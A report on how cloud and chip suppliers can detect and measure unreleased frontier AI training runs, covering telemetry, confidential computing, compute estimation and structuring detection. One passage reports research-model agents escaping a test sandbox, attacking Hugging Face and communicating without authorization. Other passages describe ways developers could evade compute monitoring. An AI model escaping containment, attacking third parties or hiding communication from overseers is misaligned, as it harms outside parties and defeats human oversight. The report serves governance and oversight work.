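# What compute providers and training-run reports reveal about unreleased frontier AI models

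## Why computing power gives a view of models that are never released

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers usually announce these models, sell access to them and publish something about how they built and tested them. But a developer may keep a model for its own research, hold it back as too risky, or plan from the start to sell nothing for years. People outside the company then have little information about the model. The company's suppliers are a partial exception. Building a frontier model takes so much computing power that hardly any developer can get it without chip makers, cloud companies, landlords and power utilities, and these suppliers know something about what their customer is doing. How much they know, and whether a government should be able to ask them for that information,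 has become a subject of its own in AI governance.

### How developers train a frontier model

A model consists mostly of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this across an enormous body of data, and one continuous effort is called a training run. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP is the usual measure of a run's size. "Compute" is the general word for the computing power a run uses.

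Ordinary processors would take too long to train a frontier model, so developers use accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. A computer, or node, may hold several accelerators. A network links many nodes into a cluster that can work on one task, and a data center supplies the cluster with power and cooling. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that clusters for frontier models contain thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators.

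Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times as much. The institute's database, *Compute-intensive models*, bases the Grok 3 figure partly on the training time on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running constantly at that speed would need nearly eight weeks to reach the Grok 3 total. No real run holds peak speed, so the actual run must have taken longer or used a larger cluster. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably well past Grok 3.

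Few companies can buy such a machine outright. Many instead rent the hardware, by the hour or under a long contract, and run their own software on it remotely. This arrangement is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and a company that rents out accelerators on this scale is a compute provider. The same hardware can also be used for inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs. A provider's busy cluster may therefore be in use to train a new model or to run an existing one.

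### What outsiders miss when a company releases nothing

Most outside checks on a model begin when it is released, because independent testers need access to it, users can report only the failures they run into, and developers tend to publish documentation at launch.

Epoch AI's count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP relies on public information. Its researchers looked through recent releases from the leading companies, the top of the public leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 33, all "publicly disclosed". When a developer hadn't published its training details, they often estimated the compute from benchmark scores, which exist only if somebody has tested the model. The list includes one model that was still in training at the time, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but they estimated its compute from a parameter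 count and a dataset size. The count would miss a model if its developer published neither figure and gave nobody access to it.

OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. By mid-November 2026 the company had released no model, product or paper, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026). Sutskever told Bloomberg at the outset that SSI's first product would be safe superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else until then (quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*).

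SSI is an extreme case of something fairly common. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new research companies, which had raised a combined $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35 percent of them had a commercial offering. Established developers hold models back too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of them described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

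A model that nobody outside its developer can use may still do harm outside. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. During the tests, agents (copies of a model that pursue a task step by step with software tools) escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the episode mainly to a research model that the company had never meant to release. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

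OpenAI had begun training several such research models in May and June, before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21. Hugging Face had no say in the testing of a model that ended up inside its servers. In November, an Anthropic spokesperson made the general point to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's paraphrase.

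### Four questions about a hidden training run

Someone outside the company might want to know:

- whether a large training run exists at all;
- how large it is;
- what it produced, meaning what the finished model can do;
- whether the developer carried it out safely.

Compute is mainly evidence of a model's existence and size. Accelerators come from a handful of makers, draw a lot of power and do a measurable amount of work. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers can probably recognize a large training run and estimate the compute it used from information they mostly already have. They add that providers cannot currently confirm what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without inspecting the customer's code and data.

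Researchers who study treaties make a similar distinction between measuring a training run and judging the model it produces. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how one country could check another's promises about AI. They separate three tasks: locating the chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a test of a model is genuine. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras, and compare a log of chip-hours with the hours the chips could have worked. Testing a model requires access to the model itself, under conditions both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluation is so young that many important properties may be impossible to assess even with that access. They have in mind a well-resourced state that is trying to cheat, which would be much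 harder to monitor than a company renting from a cloud provider, but measuring a far more cooperative developer's training run would still not be enough to judge its model.

The size of a training run is a rough guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI calls training compute "a useful proxy" for what a model can do. The EU's AI Act relies on this link when it presumes "systemic risks" above 10^25 FLOP, as does the 2023 US executive order, which set its main reporting threshold at 10^26. But the link is loose: when Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An official who had seen only the compute records would have thought the model considerably weaker than it was. A large run is therefore a good reason to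 start asking questions, but a smaller run is less reassuring than the thresholds might suggest.

The OpenAI incident shows how little a compute provider's measurements reveal about a model's safety. A provider could in principle have logged that a large run was under way in late spring, and how large it was. OpenAI's later review of the agents' written reasoning found that unauthorized communication between agents had become more frequent over the course of a training run that fed into the model. A count of chip-hours would not show this. Even OpenAI did not fully understand the problem at the time. One of its teams had noticed some of this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp its significance.

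### Who holds which piece

As a rough guide, each supplier knows what it needs to know in order to deliver the goods and send a bill.

| Party | What it normally knows | What it normally does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own code, data, test results and plans | What rival developers are doing |
| Cloud provider | The customer's name, the chips it rents, the hours it uses them, basic hardware measurements | The customer's code and data, and how the model performs |
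| Chip seller | How many chips it sold, of what type, to whom and when | What the buyer runs on them and, if the buyer is a cloud company, often who rents them |
| Data center's landlord and power company | The site, the size of the power connection, the electricity consumed | What kind of task the electricity feeds |
| Government | What the law obliges others to report, and what it obtains by warrant or inspection | Most of the above, unless it asks |

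The developer knows by far the most about an unreleased model, and governments depend on the developer's own account for most of what they learn. Heim and colleagues warn that such self-reporting may not always be reliable, because companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. Competitors are no better informed than governments. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A compute supplier's records are attractive mainly because they come from someone other than the developer.

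Even limited records can put an upper bound on the size of a training run. Suppose a chip seller knows only that a company has had 10,000 H100s for thirty days. At peak speed, those chips could have done at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. The seller can therefore rule out a training run on the scale of Grok 3, at least on those chips. It cannot tell whether the company trained one model that month, trained twenty small ones, or left the machines idle. Narrowing that down requires usage records, which the cluster's operator holds. SSI's suppliers are Google and Nvidia, which see different information.

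### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for drawing on this knowledge. They want compute providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state, and compare this role to that of banks, which the law already requires to identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit transfers. There are far fewer compute providers able to host a frontier run than there are banks, which should make the scheme easier to administer. Their proposal gives providers four roles.

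*Securing* means protecting the developer's work from theft or sabotage with guards and locks at the site, up-to-date firmware, firewalls, and separation between customers' machines. The most valuable thing to protect is usually the model's weights, its trained parameters, because a thief who has them can run the model. Heim and colleagues think ordinary provider security, with adequate investment by the customer, is probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers but not expert, persistent ones.

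*Record keeping* is the collection and storage of information about who used which machines and how much. Providers already keep many of these records for billing and to check whether they met their service commitments. In the proposal, the records would show officials where AI development is heading, link heavy use to an actual legal entity, and let investigators reconstruct events after an accident. Providers would not need to analyze the records at this stage.

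*Verifying* means that the provider actively checks that the customer is who it claims to be and that it uses the machines as it says it does. A developer might say it used its computing time to train several small models, each below a reporting threshold, when the provider's measurements look more like one large run. The provider could then ask for an explanation and refer the case to a regulator if the answer is unconvincing.

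*Enforcing* means restricting or cutting off a customer's access to computing power. Because a provider controls the hardware, it can close an account, reduce the number of chips available, or refuse to start a very large job until the developer proves that it has notified the government. These measures work well against a customer but poorly against a particular model. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider cannot currently single out one model for shutdown without seeing the customer's code or data.

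The scheme treats reporting to the government separately from keeping records. A provider could keep records for years and hand them over only under a warrant, or the law could require it to report every run above a certain size as it happens. This choice determines how soon the government learns of an unreleased model, and it draws the strongest privacy objections. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse and government overreach, and they would limit the rules to cover only the few corporate customers whose usage reaches frontier scale. That spares ordinary cloud users but does little to reassure a developer whose compute budget is a trade secret. The researchers also describe their proposal as a conceptual model rather than a finished policy, and much of it depends on the technical claim that a provider can learn enough by observing a customer's machines from the outside.

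## What a cloud provider can see while a customer trains

A provider that doesn't read a customer's code can learn about a training run only from its own account records and equipment. Heim and colleagues sort the available information into five layers: who the customer is, what it has rented, how the cluster behaves as a whole, how the chips inside each machine behave, and what code and data the customer is running. They drew on the privacy policies of six companies (Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft) and on six interviews with large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The interviews are now more than two years old, but Google Cloud, the cloud business of one of SSI's two suppliers, publishes enough about its practices to show which of their findings still hold.

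### Five layers, from the account to the code

**Customer identity.** A provider typically holds names, email addresses, phone numbers, card or bank details and tax identifiers, and sometimes government identity documents. It also logs the IP addresses, devices and time zones of the people who use the account. These records show which organization is paying and roughly where its staff are. Identity is the easiest layer to falsify, since a customer can register through a shell company and connect through another country. Heim and colleagues think providers can afford much more thorough checks on the few customers at frontier scale. Banks, for instance, sometimes commission intelligence reports on who ultimately owns a risky client.

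The provider allocates the machines, so its **billing records** show how many accelerators a customer has, of what type, and for how long. They also show how much data enters and leaves the cluster. Providers already keep these records, and Heim and colleagues judge them highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Like a chip seller's sales figures, though, the records measure how much computing capacity a customer has, not how much of it the customer uses.

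Cloud providers track power consumption and the traffic between machines to find faults. Both rise when a large job starts. A customer could distort these readings, for example by running pointless calculations to keep the power draw steady, but this would probably slow training. If a training run costs $100 million, a 10 percent slowdown adds about $10 million.

**Machine readings.** A provider may be able to read how busy each accelerator's processing units are and how heavily the chip is using its memory. Some chips also count the instructions they execute, although reading the counters may require the manufacturer's software. Heim and colleagues were less certain about this layer. They thought some providers collected the readings and others could have done so with existing tools. A customer could again disguise its work, but this would slow it down somewhat. The readings are also more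 sensitive than a power bill because they can expose details of the customer's data.

Anyone who wants to know what a model was trained on, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, needs the customer's code, data and settings. Providers do not routinely collect these, and Heim and colleagues write that providers typically cannot retain or inspect them, by design.

Evidence beyond the interviews supports their account of the cluster and machine readings. Microsoft, Google and Alibaba have published research on how they gather and analyze such measurements, and some of the underlying data is public. Google's current documents support most of the rest, with two exceptions: Google collects more data from inside the machine than the interviews suggest, and its staff may open customer files for a wider range of reasons than the interviews suggest.

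### What Google measures by default

A customer who rents Google's TPUs gets a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that behaves as if it were the customer's own. Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* lists more than twenty measurements of these machines. They include:

- the share of time each chip is working, and how many of its possible operations it is performing;
- the amount of memory in use and the rate at which the chip reads and writes it;
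- the number of active chips, and the block of the cluster in which they sit;
- the timing, size and type of the data exchanges between groups of chips that share a job;
- the name and version of the machine-learning framework, and how long the current job has held the chips.

The framework is the toolkit the customer used to write its training program, so Google learns a little about the software without opening any files. Exchanges between chips may reveal more. During training, groups of chips commonly send one another an adjustment for every parameter, so the volume of that traffic could hint at the model's size.

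By default, Google collects machine readings from TPUs that Heim and colleagues could say only that some providers collect. But many of these readings come from a program that runs inside the customer's virtual machine. Chatterjee and Nasiri explain in *Stop Training Blind* that Google pre-installs this collector on its standard operating system for TPUs. The collector starts automatically and sends its measurements to Google's global monitoring database, but the customer can stop it with a single command. Customers who bring their own operating system have to install the collector to get its readings.

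A customer can avoid observation much more easily by stopping these readings than by disguising the workload. It would lose some help with diagnosing faults, but the training run need not slow down. Google would still know that it had assigned the chips, and it might well notice if several thousand of them stopped sending readings at once. The readings are therefore weak evidence about a customer with something to hide, though they are useful evidence about an ordinary one.

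Activity on Nvidia's GPUs is harder to hide on Google Cloud. According to the *GCE GPU monitoring guide* by abhijithmp and Abhay_Ketkar, Google takes some readings from the infrastructure around the customer's machine ("out-of-band") and others from inside the machine's operating system ("in-band"). Changing the operating system does not obviously interfere with the out-of-band readings. Google offers these for recent GPU machines that the customer has reserved, but not for the cheap spot machines that it can reclaim at short notice.

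The inside set includes measurements of how the GPUs communicate, which Google also collects by default. Google has a commercial reason to collect them, because they help it find "stragglers", slow machines that can delay all the others in a job spread over thousands of chips. It also uses models to predict from its hardware readings which GPUs will fail. Most developers probably want this service, so many will leave the monitoring on even when they have the right to refuse it.

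### What Google's staff may open

Google operates the hardware and software beneath an ordinary virtual machine, so it could in principle copy what the customer keeps in memory. Contracts and internal controls restrict such access.

Google applies stricter rules to a customer's files than to measurements of how the customer uses its services. Google Cloud's August 2023 privacy notice classifies usage, operational status and performance metrics as "Service Data", which Google uses primarily to deliver its services. Most of the readings above fit that description. The content a customer uploads, which would include its training data and saved model weights, is "Customer Data". In the *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, Google agrees to process Customer Data only to provide, secure and monitor the service and to follow the customer's instructions. Employees and contractors may access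 the data "only as strictly necessary" for those purposes.

Under the addendum's terms on data breaches, Google also has no obligation to assess Customer Data for information subject to specific legal requirements. When the contract ends, Google allows a recovery period of up to 30 days, then deletes the remaining data within at most another 180 days, unless the law requires it to keep the data. An investigator who hears of a training run a year later may therefore find invoices but no copy of the model.

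Google's staff need a valid justification to access Customer Data, and Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* lists the permitted ones. Staff may access content to answer a support request, fix a technical fault, check whether an outage has affected the customer, or comply with legal process. The broadest justification is a review for security, fraud, abuse or compliance, which includes checking whether a customer is obeying Google's terms of service and using the service in line with regulatory regimes such as anti-money-laundering rules.

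That goes beyond what Heim and colleagues described in 2024, which was that providers would not access customer data without permission except when necessary to maintain the cluster or obey the law. They also proposed that providers write safety conditions for AI development into their terms of service. If Google did so, its existing grounds for access would seem to let staff open files when strictly necessary to check compliance. Google's possible reluctance to do this to a customer that might be paying for tens of thousands of chips would then be a bigger obstacle than any lack of a right to do it.

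The customer can find out about most such access, but only if it has switched on the relevant logs. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists TPUs and ordinary virtual machines among the products covered. Each log entry gives the time, the resource, the reason, and the employer, job type and location of the person who accessed it. The sample entry in Google's documentation shows that a US-based engineer read a stored file while in Canada to handle a numbered support case. A customer can also require Google to ask for approval first, although Google approves emergency access automatically and logs it.

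According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the logs have no entry when the law forbids Google to notify the customer, or when staff run a query that does not target Customer Data, such as one for the average size of records across many customers. The logs therefore would not necessarily show a developer that Google had studied its hardware readings.

According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*, Google's policy is to direct a government that wants Customer Data to ask the customer for it. If Google discloses information about an organization's account, it notifies the account's administrator beforehand, unless the request legally prohibits notice. This protects developers' trade secrets, but it also means that an official who wants an independent check on an unreleased model is directed to the developer. The official would need legal process to get the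 files from Google, and a prohibition on notice to keep the developer from being notified.

These are Google's standard terms. A developer that rents at frontier scale has the bargaining power to negotiate its own, and probably does.

### How the view shrinks with other forms of hosting

Google's documents describe an arrangement in which the provider owns and operates nearly everything beneath the customer's software. Developers can also have a whole cluster to themselves, put their own chips in a rented building, or buy chips and put them wherever they like, and a supplier can't observe whatever it no longer operates.

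| Arrangement | What the supplier still operates | What it can normally observe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | Building, network, machines and the software that separates customers | Customer, chips and hours rented, power, traffic, and machine readings where it collects them |
| Dedicated cluster | Building, network and machines, sometimes without its own software on them | Customer, chips reserved, power and traffic; machine readings depend on the setup |
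| Leased building, customer's own chips | Building, cooling and power supply | Tenant, size of the power connection, electricity used |
| Chips sold outright | Nothing after delivery, apart from repairs and support | Buyer, type and number of chips, delivery address |

In a shared cloud, the provider has to track machines closely because it moves them between customers. Customers who pay by the hour tend to release machines they don't need, so the bill reflects actual use fairly well.

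The bill is less informative for a dedicated cluster, because the customer has paid for the chips in advance. The customer may also choose "bare metal", running its own operating system directly on the hardware. The provider can still monitor some of these machines. abhijithmp and Abhay_Ketkar extend their account of Google's monitoring to bare-metal machines with supported GPU types, and Google offers the outside readings to customers with reservations in particular. A large customer on a reserved cluster may therefore be easier to observe than a small one on spot machines, depending on the hardware and the monitoring that the provider and customer agree on.

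A provider loses more visibility when the customer brings its own chips. As a landlord, it can see a building's electricity use jump from almost nothing to 50 megawatts and stay there, but it can't tell from that which accelerators are inside or what job they are doing. The developer now collects the detailed readings needed to run a large cluster.

A chip maker that sells its products outright knows even less about their use, and may lose track of where they are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites evidence of large-scale diversion of AI chips to countries under US export controls. It also mentions buyers who connected large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs to train AI, which breached Nvidia's terms of service. A seller that receives no measurements from its chips has little chance of noticing such a breach.

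Suppliers' records are more useful when combined. Electricity records could show whether the chips on a seller's invoice were running at all, but neither supplier has both sets unless the developer or a government puts them together.

### Confidential computing

A cloud customer can limit what the provider sees by encrypting its stored files, and Google lets customers keep the encryption keys outside Google's systems. But the files ordinarily have to be decrypted before an accelerator can train a model on them, and anyone who controls the underlying machine may then be able to read the data.

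Confidential computing closes this gap with a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The details differ between chips, but the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes the information that others need to check its signatures.
2. When the customer starts a job, the chip sets aside memory that the provider's software cannot read. The provider can still switch the machine off.
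3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into the protected area. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint, which engineers call an attestation.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it meant to run. If they match, it sends the key to its data.
5. The chip decrypts the data inside the protected area and encrypts whatever leaves it.

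Confidential computing prevents the cloud provider from reading the customer's code, data or weights. Even if the contract allowed Google's staff to inspect the customer's memory, they could not read its contents. The provider still has most of its billing and cluster data, including how many chips it has rented out and for how long, how much electricity they use, and how much traffic passes between machines.

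The same signed statement could also give outsiders some facts that power and traffic data cannot. Suppose a regulator and a developer agree on a test program. The developer runs it in the protected area, and the chip signs a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the program and the model. The regulator can then confirm the result without receiving the model. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer might prove in a similar way that it had used a particular dataset, or had left one out.

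Such a proof covers only the job the developer chooses to submit. A developer could submit an older, weaker model for the test and hide its best one, unless the regulator could link the tested model's fingerprint to the large training run in the provider's records. The regulator would therefore need the cruder billing and cluster data as well as confidential computing.

Technology that keeps a customer's work hidden from the host is already sold commercially. By early 2024, Nvidia's H100 and data-center processors from AMD and Intel came with trusted execution environments, and Google Cloud currently lists confidential computing as an available feature of its virtual machines. Proving facts about a training run to an outsider is still mostly research. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in production. Organizations such as Mithril Security and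 OpenMined were developing software for private audits of finished models, but less work addressed training itself. One published method for verifying training data required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier, which defeats much of the purpose.

The problems were still open a year later. O'Gara and colleagues based their report on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They discuss chips that could reliably report how much computing a job had used, what data it had processed, and how many connected accelerators it had run on. They suggest encrypting the links between components to establish the number of accelerators. This could help show which chips were working together and, if a law required it, limit how many could work together.

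Certifying a frontier training run is much harder than certifying one machine. Tens of thousands of chips would have to produce reports that fit together, and developers use different chip designs and network layouts. O'Gara and colleagues also list as obstacles the cost, the years it can take to get a change into commercial hardware, and the risk that the reports leak trade secrets.

O'Gara and colleagues put particular weight on physical tampering and want protection that could withstand attackers with a state's resources. In a cloud, the customer that might want to cheat never touches the chip, and the provider that holds it usually has no reason to forge statements on the customer's behalf. A developer that owns its hardware has both the motive and the access. Self-reporting chips are most needed in that case, because no provider is watching, but their reports would also be easiest to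 fake.

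## Estimating how much computation a customer has used

A cloud provider that wants to know the size of a customer's training run has to convert its records of chips and hours into a number of operations. The conversion takes one line:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds

The provider's billing records supply the first and last terms. They count time by the second or hour for machines rented on demand and by the day or month for reserved ones. The peak speed, which comes from the chip maker's specifications, is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait for data from memory or results from other chips. In practice, chips spend a good deal of time waiting. Utilization is the share of the peak that a job reaches, and the provider has to assume a value for it or measure it.

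Engineers also use "utilization" to mean the share of time a chip is doing any work. A chip can be busy all day and still perform only a third of the operations it is capable of, so a provider that put the busy-time figure into the formula would overstate the total threefold.

### How many chips it takes to reach 10^26 operations

The main reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order was 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so at 34 percent utilization it performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. A customer would need about 38,000 of these chips to reach the threshold in that time.

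Heim and colleagues estimate the number at around 60,000 for the same chip, utilization and period. Their footnote gives no peak speed, but their estimate implies a peak of about 630 trillion operations a second. They may have assumed a slower version of the H100 or left a generous margin. A provider that used 60,000 chips as its cutoff would ignore a customer with 45,000, even though that customer could pass the threshold in eleven weeks at the higher peak speed.

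The number of H100s needed to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days varies with both assumptions:

| Assumed peak speed (operations a second) | 25% utilization | 34% utilization | 45% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 trillion | 82,000 | 60,000 | 45,000 |
| 989 trillion (16-bit numbers) | 52,000 | 38,000 | 29,000 |
| 1,979 trillion (8-bit numbers) | 26,000 | 19,000 | 14,000 |

The highest answer is nearly six times the lowest, although none of the assumptions is absurd.

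The executive order also set a reporting threshold for clusters with fast connections between their machines, at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold would contain about 101,000 H100s and take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 34 days at 34 percent utilization. The 38,000 chips in the first example have a combined peak of less than 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so their owner could have trained a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the cluster threshold was too high to cover every machine capable of training a frontier model.

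### Rental records and hardware measurements

With rental records alone, a provider can calculate a ceiling on a customer's computation by assuming 100 percent utilization. Assuming a typical value, such as 34 percent, gives a best guess, which may be too low. The two figures can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 90 days, the ceiling at the 16-bit peak is 2.3 × 10^26 operations and the best guess is 7.8 × 10^25. The customer has passed 10^26 only if its utilization was above about 43 percent, which the provider cannot determine from the invoice.

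To settle how much computation a customer has used, the provider needs measurements from the hardware. The most direct come from the chip's own instruction counters, but reading these in detail can slow a job greatly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) discusses a monitoring scheme that read such counters with one of Nvidia's debugging tools, which added between 1,200 and 5,300 percent to a job's running time. Even at the low end, a 90-day training run would take more than three years.

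Rahman and Tajdari instead collected nine standard readings that Nvidia's GPUs provide with no measurable slowdown, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. None of the nine is a count of operations, so a provider with only these readings must infer the count. Nvidia's data-center monitoring software can also measure how active the chip's matrix-calculating circuits are, which is much closer to the formula's input.

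A provider can estimate computation indirectly from memory traffic. A chip has to fetch the numbers it works on, and engineers can estimate how many operations a given kind of job performs for each byte it moves. Multiplying that figure by the number of bytes moved gives an estimate of total operations, provided the engineers have guessed the kind of job correctly. Power is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations. The provider therefore has to calibrate the relationship for each type of hardware.

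All these measurements still include work that may have nothing to do with the final model, such as failed attempts and small experiments. The provider can compare them with the customer's own account of the run. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the standard rule that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Two of the six are used to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token and trains on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need about 10^26 operations. If the provider had measured three times as many, it would have good reason to ask about the rest. Restarts after hardware faults, and calculations that the software repeats to save memory, might explain part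 of the gap.

### What can throw the estimate off

Number format is an easily overlooked source of error in the table above. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and developers can mix formats within a run. A provider that assumed 16-bit arithmetic could therefore report half the true total. Its ceiling would also be wrong, because a ceiling must assume the fastest format the customer could have used. Counters that separate operations by number format would solve the problem, but Heim and colleagues note that it would be unusual for a provider to monitor an individual customer this closely, and difficult on bare-metal machines.

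Even with an accurate total, the provider can't tell whether the customer trained one large model, trained many small ones or used most of the compute to answer users' questions. The network layout can rule out some of these possibilities, because machines with no connection to one another cannot have worked on the same parallel job. To distinguish between the rest, the provider has to identify the kind of task from its traces in the hardware, which is a separate problem.

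Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide which computation to count. In this stage of training, the model attempts many problems, software scores its answers, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and developers may run it on different chips from those that adjust the parameters. A provider that counts only the chips that appear to be training will leave out much of the computation, but if it also counts inference, it may include an ordinary chatbot service. Its usual utilization figure may also be too high, because generating text tends to leave more of a chip's calculating capacity unused.

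Rules have also differed on what to count. The EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate artificial training data, while the executive order did not, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Current rules also leave out the compute used to build reward models, the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. A developer and its provider could therefore report different totals for the same model in good faith.

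### Work spread over several providers

A customer might also divide its work among several providers so that none of them records a total above the threshold. Researchers call this "structuring", after the practice of breaking a large bank transaction into smaller ones to avoid a report. The parts of the job may run one after another or at the same time. A provider can detect structuring across its own data centers fairly easily because it holds all the records, but when the work is spread over different companies, each company has only some of the records.

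Heim and colleagues think a well-placed threshold would discourage developers from splitting a training run among providers. Each new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were set just above today's largest runs, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below it at each one, and there may not be that many. The threshold would be much less effective against a run only slightly above it, which a developer could split between two providers. Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, would have needed five.

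Providers can record how fast a customer is using compute as well as how much it has used. A cluster that sustains 10^19 operations a second will reach 10^26 operations in just under four months. Its provider can notice that rate within days, even if the customer leaves after one month with a modest total. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both the rate and the total. GovAI's earlier paper, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, recommended that governments monitor use below the reporting threshold, partly to find work that a customer had split up.

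Seferis and Fist combine these ideas into a procedure. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, that each provider verifies its customers, and that the providers share reports on large jobs with one another or with a central body. The reports could use codes in place of customers' names. The procedure has two stages:

1. Each provider compares every job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. It labels a job above all three as training and a job above only one or two as potential training. The limit on total operations has to be low because small jobs add up. For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.
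2. Whoever holds the combined records adds up each customer's flagged jobs. This covers jobs that ran in sequence, and jobs that ran in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, someone inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist want to make an evasive training run so slow that the model is out of date by the time it is finished, though they don't expect to make such a run impossible. They assume that a developer will wait at most 18 months, and they would set the rate limit so low that a run under it would take at least three years. For a run of 10^26 operations, the limit would be roughly 10^18 operations per second, or about 3,100 H100s at 34 percent utilization.

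A limit that low would probably flag many companies that are doing nothing unusual. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms, partly because so few companies can afford frontier training. That is a good argument for customers with 38,000 chips, but it is weaker for those with 3,100.

They conclude that detection is "most likely technically feasible", but they reasoned through scenarios and did not test the procedure on real cloud records. They say the procedure would fail if a customer trained parts of a model almost independently, with hardly any data passing between them. The experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, but used only four servers of eight accelerators each and models of up to a billion parameters. They argue that training a frontier model would still produce conspicuous traffic after such a cut. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats the danger as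 more immediate. It lists a higher risk of structuring among the consequences of these methods, and mentions a goal of training models at the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025.

Rahman and Tajdari point out that the procedure also depends on each provider's ability to recognize training on its own chips. If a customer can disguise its training as other work, there are no flagged jobs to add up.

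The larger obstacle for now is that nobody has to keep or share the necessary records. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, no binding rule requires US cloud providers to check who their customers are or report what they find to officials. Providers could voluntarily exchange this information with each other, but Heim and colleagues warn that sharing details of customers' training runs raises antitrust and commercial questions.

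### How well total compute indicates capability

Governments set compute thresholds to find capable models, but developers have learned to reach the same capability with less compute. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If this rate has held since October 2023, when the executive order set its threshold, a capability that took 10^26 operations then takes about 3.7 × 10^24 now, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. About 1,400 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days, less than half the number that the rate limit above was meant to catch. Seferis and Fist say that their method would still work as long as someone keeps revising the limits.

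Better algorithms make capabilities cheaper to reproduce. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a stylized RAND model in which improving hardware and spreading knowledge also reduce the cost once somebody has demonstrated a capability, so more actors find it worth acquiring. The model doesn't measure how fast this happens, but it suggests that a fixed threshold protects best against the first developer to reach a capability and less well against each later one.

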